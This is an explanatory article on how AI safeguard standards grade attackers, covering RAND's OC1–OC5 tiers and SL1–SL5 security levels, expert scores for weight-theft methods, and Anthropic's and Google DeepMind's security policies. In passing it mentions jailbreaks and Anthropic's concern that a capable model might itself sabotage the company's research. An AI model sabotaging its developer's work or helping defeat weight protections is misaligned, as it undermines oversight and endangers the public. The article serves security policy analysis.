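# Grading attackers by resources and expertise in AI safeguard standards

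## Why do AI safeguard standards grade attackers at all?

AI safeguard standards set how well a developer must protect a powerful AI model from people who would steal it or use it to do serious harm. Many of them define the required protection by the kind of attacker it must stop, such as an amateur, a criminal gang, or the intelligence service of a large state. These categories, called attacker tiers, group attackers by money, people, skill, time, infrastructure or existing access. The developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic have drawn on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which has five tiers of attacking operation (OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity") and five matching levels of protection (SL1 to SL5, for "security level").

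### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are the expensive part of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights hold the result of that spending on computing power, data and research, in files that run to terabytes.

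Running a stolen copy costs very little by comparison. RAND put the computing cost of generating answers at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for models of that time. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the model had before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

Most of the developer's restrictions do not carry over to a stolen copy of the model. A thief who runs the model on other machines avoids the developer's filters on requests and answers, its monitoring, and its ability to close accounts. The developer has also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out, anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo that training. The developer cannot recall the copy, either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this point in the *International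 AI Safety Report* about "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights, and they expect stolen weights to pose similar risks. A stolen model would probably also be more capable than an open-weight one, since closed models are on average ahead of open ones.

Whether this has already happened depends partly on the definition. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two statements are consistent only if a leak doesn't count as theft, a distinction that hardly matters to anyone worried about what people do with the copy.

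### Theft, misuse and insiders

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission, for example by breaking into a server or bribing an engineer. In misuse, the attacker opens an account like any other customer and tries to get dangerous help from the model, often with a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets past the model's safeguards. An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or secrets who abuses that access, alone or for an outside party.

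Someone skilled at jailbreaking a model may not know how to move terabytes out of a guarded data centre, and an insider may need neither skill because their employer has already given them access. The defences differ as well. Encrypting the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, nor does a filter on the chat product prevent theft. RAND's 2024 study covers theft of the weights and puts misuse of legitimate interfaces out of scope, so its tiers describe only attackers trying to steal a model.

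An insider who copies the weights commits theft, while one who uses the company's own tools to cause harm is closer to a well-placed misuser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends that developers of the most capable models account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, and that the resulting controls apply to everyone up to the chief executive.

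### Secure against whom?

Suppose a company keeps a model's weights encrypted on a few servers. The software is up to date, and staff log in with a password and a second factor. Is the model secure?

A hobbyist tries to break into the servers with published exploits and guessed passwords. Both methods fail because the software is patched and logging in requires a second factor. The servers are therefore secure against this attacker.

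A criminal group has money, months to work and a few specialists. It might send an engineer a convincing fake help-desk message, pay a contractor, or plant a doctored cable on somebody's desk (RAND mentions one, priced at $180, that gives full remote control of a device). Any of these could give the group access to a machine inside the company. It might then be able to steal the weights, depending largely on how many staff accounts can read them.

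A state intelligence service can do all of that and more. It may know of flaws in common software that the makers have not discovered, tamper with equipment before delivery, or get its own candidate hired at the company. To show the scale, RAND cites a newspaper report of 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011 and remarks by an FBI director implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. Estimates of what a break-in costs are misleading here because they reflect what a newcomer would pay. If developing a way into a web browser costs $500,000, a service that already has one pays far less to use it again. The servers in the example are probably not secure against such an opponent. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

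The servers were the same in all three cases, so an outsider learns nothing from a developer's assurance that its weights are "secure" until the developer adds against whom. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on protecting research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ask what an organisation would likely have to do to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. The asset matters as much as the adversary. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so one company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its know-how.

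AI safeguard standards grade attackers mainly because of the burden of defending every model against the strongest ones. RAND assumes that frontier models have to stay available online to customers, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for know-how to involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, some of which may be impossible without government help. Few developers would accept such measures for a model that poses no unusual danger, and there would be little reason to ask them to.

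### Rules of the form "if this, then that"

Developers use frontier safety policies to match the expense of protections to the danger a model poses. A developer commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and to delaying the model if those protections are not ready. Such rules are usually called "if-then commitments". People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on a rule of this kind, since it requires little beyond testing until a model gets near the threshold.

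The first of these policies appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, eleven cover the security of weights, and all twelve cover safeguards on models in use.

The Carnegie Endowment paper describes one such rule in detail. The rule applies once a model can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person is probably college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and has no deep expertise in the field. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist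 or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

Developers have since had to act on rules like this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger measures against misuse and theft that the company applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required it to judge separately whether its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse and whether the model's weights were highly protected against non-state attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

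### The two places where attackers enter

Attackers matter to the "if" half of the rule because they are the people who would gain from the model. Their gain is called uplift, meaning how much having the model improves someone's ability to do harm. Uplift depends on what the person already knows, since a specialist learns little from advice that would greatly improve a beginner's chances. It also depends on which tools the model is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as quoted in METR's comparison, concerns help to "novice" actors, measured against the tools available in 2021.

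In the "then" half, attackers are the people who could defeat the safeguards, whether by jailbreaking the product, stealing the weights or abusing a position inside the company. They are often not the same people as in the "if" half. The college-educated beginner in the Carnegie Endowment's example could hardly break into a data centre, but a criminal group might. If the group then sold or published the stolen weights, the beginner would have them too. The weights therefore have to be secured against the most capable thief who might plausibly pass them on, regardless of the beginner's own hacking skill. Conversely, a state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from a model that can only tutor beginners, though it might badly want one that can do advanced research.

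Anthropic's 2026 policy shows how much the people a model might help can differ from the attackers its safeguards should stop. The two groups are similar for known chemical and biological weapons, where the threshold concerns help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the recommended safeguards should hold against individuals and relatively small teams. For models that can automate the work of whole research teams, the threshold describes only what the model can do, not whom it might help, but the recommended safeguards have to hold against users backed by top-tier states and malicious insiders with the highest levels of access. A single tier number for a model would blur these differences because readers could not tell whether it referred to the person helped or the person kept out.

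### Fixed levels, or each organisation to its own?

A standard can name an attacker without using a fixed set of levels. RAND supports fixed levels mainly for calibration. It argues that without a common reference for threats, measures and results, organisations can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. Those differences may be fine, even useful, when a company mostly risks its own money, but they are a problem when other people could be harmed. A developer that loses its weights loses a commercial asset, but if the model can help somebody build a weapon, most of the damage falls on the public, who had no say in how the company's security team pictured its enemies. Shared levels would also give policymakers a way to question companies about their plans.

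Developers' commitments show some sign of the divergence RAND feared. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment. This doesn't show that common levels would fix the divergence, but experience in other dangerous industries suggests they might help. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, RAND lists defined security requirements as one of four foundations of a working regime, along with capable institutions, verification and enforcement. Inspectors need something definite to inspect against. RAND also names proportionality as a guiding principle, which is an argument for having several levels rather than one.

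According to RAND, broad cybersecurity frameworks, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved away from predefined levels and towards helping each organisation define its own requirements. This makes sense for frameworks that have to serve very different organisations. A prescriptive list can also distract a security team from what its own systems need. RAND acknowledges this, but argues that an organisation can follow a flexible framework faithfully and still be insecure. It makes its own levels more prescriptive, like existing standards for narrower types of system, because frontier models resemble one another more than computer systems in general do. But it describes the measures it lists for each level as a starting point, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

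Anthropic has recently moved towards flexibility. Its 2026 policy structures the industry-wide recommendations around strong arguments for safety instead of the numbered AI Safety Levels it used before because, the company says, nobody can yet specify in detail which protections future models will need. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's", which is nearly the same warning RAND gave two years earlier. It would prefer that third parties judge whether the arguments are adequate. Anthropic still describes the level of security it has in mind for the more dangerous models as "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

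That last detail suggests that the two sides disagree more about checklists than about attackers. A fixed list of controls may become outdated, and there is a good case for letting each organisation choose its own, but a much weaker one for letting each define "a capable attacker" for itself, at least where outsiders bear the risk.

A common scale of attackers should meet three tests. The lines between tiers should be based on evidence about what different attackers can do. The tiers should fit each kind of threat, including customers who use jailbreaks, disgruntled employees, and the outside thieves for whom RAND designed them. And a developer who knows which tier a model must withstand should be able to work out how much protection to build.

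## How do RAND's five attacker tiers work?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines each tier by the number of people in an attacking operation, their skill, the time they spend, their budget, and the infrastructure and access they have before they begin. Infrastructure includes servers to attack from and ready-made hacking tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

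| Tier and title | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
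| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | None for outsiders. Insiders have significant access but much less money and skill |
| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast, plus state powers such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified |
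| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Same range of fields, but years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state powers | Access developed over decades |

The figures are rough upper limits, because each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team it describes. An attacker with $100,000 therefore counts as OC3, although that is ten times OC2's budget and a tenth of OC3's. The gaps are wide because there are only five tiers. RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, not as distinct kinds of attacker.

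### One state, several tiers

Each tier describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. OC2 covers individual professional hackers, and also capable hacking groups when the attack is untargeted or a low priority for them. Experienced hackers count as OC1 when they send everybody the same attack and wait for someone to fall for it. A state's intelligence service can mount a cheap OC2 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. According to RAND, the leading states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

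Operations in the top tier, OC5, are probably so rare because of their cost. One OC5 operation costs $1 billion, as much as a hundred OC4 operations at the full $10 million each. RAND cites a budget of at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, and an alleged $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. If the North Korean figure is annual, the country could pay for 40 to 80 full-price OC4 operations a year, but a single OC5 operation would take its entire hacking budget for 15 to 30 months. A developer therefore has to guess how highly governments would prioritize getting its model, as well as know which ones want it.

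The tiers' titles are only examples of who might fall into each one, and where a title and definition conflict, the definition applies. Two criminals with $5,000 and a few weeks are running an OC2 operation, even if they are called a syndicate. A private firm with 100 specialists and $10 million has the people and money of OC4, but it doesn't meet the full definition unless a state gives it legal cover and powers of interception.

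Each tier includes, by definition, every capacity of the tiers below it. RAND acknowledges that attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access, and that a single scale simplifies this. The scale lets one number describe a defence, because a system that holds against OC4 should also hold against OC1 to OC3. But RAND assumed this nesting rather than finding it by studying attackers. The assumption fits insiders least well, because it implies that an OC4 team starting from outside can match the access a senior researcher already has.

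### Money, people and time

The budget grows by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100 from OC1 to OC5, a millionfold increase in all. The headcount is one for the first two tiers and then grows tenfold at each step.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per person | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Working days, all people together | 5 | 20 | 1,250 | 25,000 | 750,000 |
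| Budget per working day | $200 | $500 | $800 | $400 | about $1,300 |

The last two rows are rougher than the first because the definitions give time only in words. Both rows use assumed times of five days for OC1, four weeks for OC2, six months for OC3, one year for OC4 and three years for OC5, with 250 working days in a year.

On these assumptions, the amount of work grows 150,000-fold across the five tiers, while the budget per person per day varies less than sevenfold. An OC5 operation is therefore expensive mostly because a thousand people work on it for years.

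OC3 and OC4 have the same budget per person, but the OC4 team works for longer, so it probably has less to spend per person per day. About $400 a day would barely cover an experienced specialist's pay in a rich country, leaving little for equipment. The OC4 team is larger and has a wider range of professions, but much of its advantage comes from legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and infrastructure that the state built for earlier operations, none of which appear in the operation's budget.

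### From interviews to scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts to find out what attackers in each tier can do. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and another six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

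The researchers settled the five tiers in consultation with these experts and then compiled a list of attack vectors, meaning single methods of getting closer to the weights. They arrived at 38 methods in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
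- physical access
- supply chains
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired

A method qualified if the researchers found evidence that it had worked in a real attack. Otherwise it could qualify if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them said that such attacks had happened without becoming public.

The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each tier. RAND showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could discuss the scores in person. The published scores run from 1 to 5 and are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which varied more for OC4 and OC5 than for the lower tiers. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each higher score covers the next 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80 percent.

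Here are seven of the 38 methods. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and therefore hasn't fixed.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks an available update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering a single zero-day and breaking in through it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large stock of zero-days ready to use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
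| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores are consistent with the budget arithmetic. Bribery, which depends largely on money, scores 4 for both OC3 and OC4, as does extortion. Wiretapping and access to a large stock of zero-days both rise from 2 to 4 between those tiers, and getting a spy hired rises from 1 to 3. These last three methods need an organisation that existed long before the operation. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because the experts could see the tier definitions when they scored.

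### What a score assumes

Each score in RAND's study describes one operation against one target, so the chance that at least one operation succeeds is higher when many of the same kind are likely. For example, a method with a 10 percent chance of working gets a score of 1, but if ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. A low score is therefore less reassuring against OC1, where there are many attackers, than against OC5.

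The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the security available everywhere, roughly SL1. When a method requires defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim had that defence. Attacks on a better-protected developer should generally be less likely to succeed than the scores indicate.

RAND counts a method as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. A criminal group's score of 4 for bribery therefore means a 60 to 80 percent chance that bribery helps in this way, which is higher than the chance of stealing the model if the theft also requires other uncertain steps. A theft that needed three steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would work about 34 percent of the time if the steps were independent and the group had no second try.

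The scores also combine ability with willingness. The experts judged whether the target would have the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, presumably because few governments would send soldiers into a data centre, even if they could. That score could rise for a model that a government wanted badly enough, without any change in the government's abilities.

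For every method, the experts scored the most capable actor in the tier. The OC3 column is therefore a composite, and no single OC3 attacker need match all of it. For example, an employee may be best placed to walk up to a server, while a professional hacker is probably best at finding software flaws.

The scores describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND marks seven of the methods as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking staff into helping), password cracking, and all five attacks specific to AI. Most of the analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warns that a company will have a much harder time if its own government has a history of using state power for such operations at home.

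The scores for each tier depend on what the attacker wants to steal. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five tiers to research know-how, they listed 44 methods, six of them new. Their experts judged several to be feasible even for OC1, including the risk from former employees. An amateur who couldn't move terabytes of weights out of a data centre might still learn a valuable technique from a former employee.

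### From scores to security levels

RAND placed each defensive measure in the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 for the method it counters. OC1 scores 3 for exploiting outdated software, so measures against this, such as keeping software up to date, start at SL1. OC3 is the lowest tier that scores above 1 for bribery, so measures against bribery start at SL3. Measures against getting a spy hired start at SL4.

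A score of 1 covers attacks with up to a 20 percent chance of success, so a developer that follows the rule may leave out measures against them. Some cut-off is necessary because nobody can defend against everything, but 20 percent is high for a loss that the developer cannot undo.

The rule separates the lower levels more clearly than it separates OC5 from OC4. The number of methods scoring above 1 rises from 10 at OC1 to 15 at OC2, 29 at OC3, 37 at OC4 and all 38 at OC5, with the largest increase at OC3. OC5 adds only military takeover, which a company's security team can hardly be expected to stop. OC5 differs from OC4 mainly in how reliably the other methods work, with 20 of them scoring 5 for OC5 and nine for OC4. The rule doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on whether a score is above 1.

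The content of SL5 therefore has to come mostly from expert judgement. This fits RAND's account of its method, in which the researchers used the scores as only one input to the lists of measures. They also considered how measures interact and whether a second barrier would hold if one failed, and they revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment. The scores and measures match only loosely at lower levels too. For example, planting a rigged device scores 2 even for amateurs, yet routine sweeps for unauthorised devices first appear at SL3.

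The levels themselves have one-line definitions, which state a result and not a list of measures:

- **SL1:** can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2:** can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2).
- **SL3:** can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- **SL4:** can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
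- **SL5:** could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5).

RAND defines systems up to SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but at SL5 it is enough that somebody "could plausibly" claim this. The SL4 definition also requires a system to stop only "most" OC4 operations, so a system might still have met it even if the developer lost its weights to one such operation after stopping several others.

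*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the definitions describe the attackers in numbers but don't specify how "likely" the defence must be to succeed. Under the ordinary meaning of "likely", one developer could claim SL3 because it expects to stop 60 percent of OC3 operations, and another because it expects to stop 95 percent.

Later work on SL5 has kept the cautious wording. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force with members from AI companies, assumes an attacker with OC5's resources of 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. It defines SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. This is slightly more ambitious than the original wording, because it drops "be claimed to" and "most", but it is still weaker than "likely".

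In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would protect trained models against the most advanced states. This is progress, but a design can show only that such protection is plausible until someone builds the facility and capable people attack it.

### An attacker between tiers

Real attackers won't always match a row of the table. For example, a single expert might have $3 million, no infrastructure and no contacts inside the company. That budget is three times OC3's limit and less than a third of OC4's, but working alone fits OC1 or OC2, and having no infrastructure fits OC1. RAND advises readers to find the tier that "best fits" the operation and then adapt their defences where the attacker differs from it.

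Averaging the columns would be a poor way to do this, because money makes up for only some shortages. It can buy software flaws, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for an individual zero-day, depending on the platform. The expert could afford the most expensive one and have $500,000 left, so for this method the expert is closer to a criminal group, which scores 4, than to a lone professional, who scores 2. The money would also pay for a large bribe, but approaching an employee without getting reported takes a skill that a good hacker may not have.

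Other work needs a team. One person cannot study a company's network, watch its offices and pursue several employees at once, so in these respects the expert stays close to OC2. The $3 million budget also cannot buy legal cover or a tap on the phone network, so it brings the expert no closer to OC4 in the ways that matter most.

OC3 is probably the best fit. The expert is weaker than a full OC3 team in most respects, but an attacker may need only one good way in, and SL2 isn't required to stop attackers who can buy costly exploits or offer large bribes. A developer worried about this person should start from SL3, then check whether its defences would survive a bribe or exploit costing more than OC3's entire $1 million budget. If the expert spent part of the money on nine experienced colleagues and rented servers, the operation would be much closer to an ordinary OC3 one, and the developer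 would also have to plan for the other capabilities in the OC3 column.

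## Which attackers must model weights withstand under company policies and laws?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have all published safety policies that address weight theft. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI specify the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, and Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon describe protections without specifying a kind of attacker. None of the seven has promised unconditionally to withstand a state determined to steal a model. The laws in Europe, California and New York largely let developers choose which attackers to plan for.

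### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which rise with the danger a model poses. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company wanted theft of an ASL-3 model to be unlikely for non-state attackers and impossible for states without significant expense. In October 2024 it spelled out which attackers were in and out of scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the lists that applied when the company first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. The company had to be "highly protected" against attempts to steal weights by:

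- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees, with large exceptions
- state-sponsored programmes that attack broadly and use no new methods

It left out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example through a new chain of exploits or a compromised employee. It also left out around ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.

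Whether the standard covers an intelligence service therefore depends on the attack. If the service sends one malicious email to thousands of companies, Anthropic has to withstand the attack, but if it spends a year studying Anthropic's network, the standard doesn't apply. RAND similarly defines its tiers by operation rather than by organisation. Most of the outsiders on Anthropic's list would fall in OC3 or below.

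Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning doesn't cover a state that steals the weights and then passes them on or loses them to someone else.

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes such large files slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file takes about eleven and a half days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time", even though the standard was already in effect.

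An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Anthropic also blocks unapproved software on staff computers and requires outside partners that run its models to have equivalent protections. Its October 2024 plans included fake model weights as bait for intruders. The policy anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and 5.2 percent did when ASL-3 began.

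### The insider exception of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders explicitly out of scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so an insider no longer had to be both to be out of scope.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, not training. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. A "basic" insider has no such access and can't request it. The ASL-3 standard therefore covers an employee in an unrelated department who would have to break in or trick a colleague, but not an engineer who can already ask for access. The two-person rule still hinders that engineer, but Anthropic doesn't have to show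 that it would stop them.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog, which it reprints in later versions of the policy. For chemical and biological weapons, it mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one that works for nearly any request) was more likely than theft to cause this. It considered the number of employees capable of stealing the weights too small to affect the risk significantly. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it mainly worried that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

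Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly disagreed within days of the launch. He objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before announcing that it had met it. He also pointed out that outsiders did not know what share of employees could access systems that process weights, and that the share might be high. Anthropic described the number as "relatively small" but gave no figure.

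After the change, ASL-3 security was weaker than RAND's SL3 in at least one respect, because the insiders in OC3 start with significant access.

Version 2.2 was much stricter about more capable models. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect weights against state-level thieves, and possibly an even higher standard. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard in detail. If it could not put the ASL-3 protections or an equivalent stopgap in place, the policy required it to delete the weights and pause training of any model at least as capable.

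### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The rewritten policy no longer makes this a general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, justifies the change by citing a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

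Version 3.4 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says the recommendations guide its planning and lobbying, but that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendation is close to its own plan. It recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over the third-party applications and software updates that staff install. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects will meet the recommendation. The word "opportunistic" suggests a weaker thief than some on the ASL-3 list, which includes criminal groups that might spend months on a single company.

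Anthropic's recommendation and its own plan differ when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. The concern is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, adjusted for the strongest plausible attackers. In its own plan, it promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, extended to more uses of the model, and doesn't mention SL4.

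The gap is similar for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The industry recommendation is again roughly SL4. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It would publish its progress for outside review. The research projects might eventually produce SL4 security or better, but the plan doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching that level.

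Anthropic would take on a firmer duty in two situations. The first is if it had a highly capable model (one past the automated-research threshold) and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would then require a strong argument, along the lines of the industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay its own work until it had that argument or lost its lead. The second is if all competitors with such models had strong protections. Anthropic would then match or exceed those protections, and delay until it could. Neither condition would be met in what seems the most likely situation, where several developers are close in capability and at least one has weak security.

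Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, on a trend likely to accelerate further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

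Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to its amended share prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have shown. It was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, and nothing newer on its policy page than an August risk report.

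By its own account, then, Anthropic has reached the point at which it recommends roughly SL4 for everyone. A similar finding would have required at least ASL-4 security under the 2025 policy, but under version 3.4 it triggers the research, logging and review described above. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, discussing which thresholds the company has crossed and whether it meets the matching recommendations. On that schedule, the next report is due by February 2027, though Anthropic may redact the details of its security.

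### Does SL4 stop the states Anthropic has in mind?

At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, even a team backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It says this would likely mean security "roughly in line with" SL4.

RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by the leading states (OC4). SL4 is not designed to stop OC5 operations, which are far larger and which those states reserve for the few targets they care about most. A model that can do the work of a top AI research team would be an obvious candidate for an OC5 operation.

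A state might still get the weights through standard operations. Suppose a developer's defences stop four out of five OC4 operations, which would count as "most" of them. If the attempts were independent, a state that tried five times would have a 67 percent chance of getting the weights at least once.

The recommendation's wording gives Anthropic some flexibility. It would base the security requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves. If the regime also bound the leading states, the remaining attackers would be weaker and SL4 might suffice. No such regime exists today. The recommendation also concerns harm rather than theft itself, so a developer could argue that a particular government would steal the model but never use it catastrophically. A company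 would probably struggle to make a strong case for that about every top-tier state.

"Roughly" and "likely" also allow for more than SL4. The 2025 policy was clearer because it made ASL-4 the minimum and warned that more might be necessary. Taken literally, the outcome Anthropic now asks for is closer to SL5. A regulator or competitor who copied only the number would adopt a weaker standard than the one described in the sentence before that number.

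### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind ties its protections to RAND's scale more directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In February 2025, the company added a recommended security level for each capability level, to show where stopping theft matters most (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) recommended SL2 for models that could help cause severe harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommended SL3 for models that had substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google at a comparable cost.

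Google DeepMind acknowledged that a leak of a model able to help with mass-casualty weapons could be highly damaging. It settled on SL2 because such a model would help people with low to medium resources, who were unlikely to be able to steal it. It chose SL3 for a model that speeds up AI research because whoever held it could go on to develop more powerful models, which society might struggle to adapt to or govern. If a model could fully automate that research, a thief with enough computing power could quickly develop models far beyond all the other danger levels, and there might be no effective defence against them.

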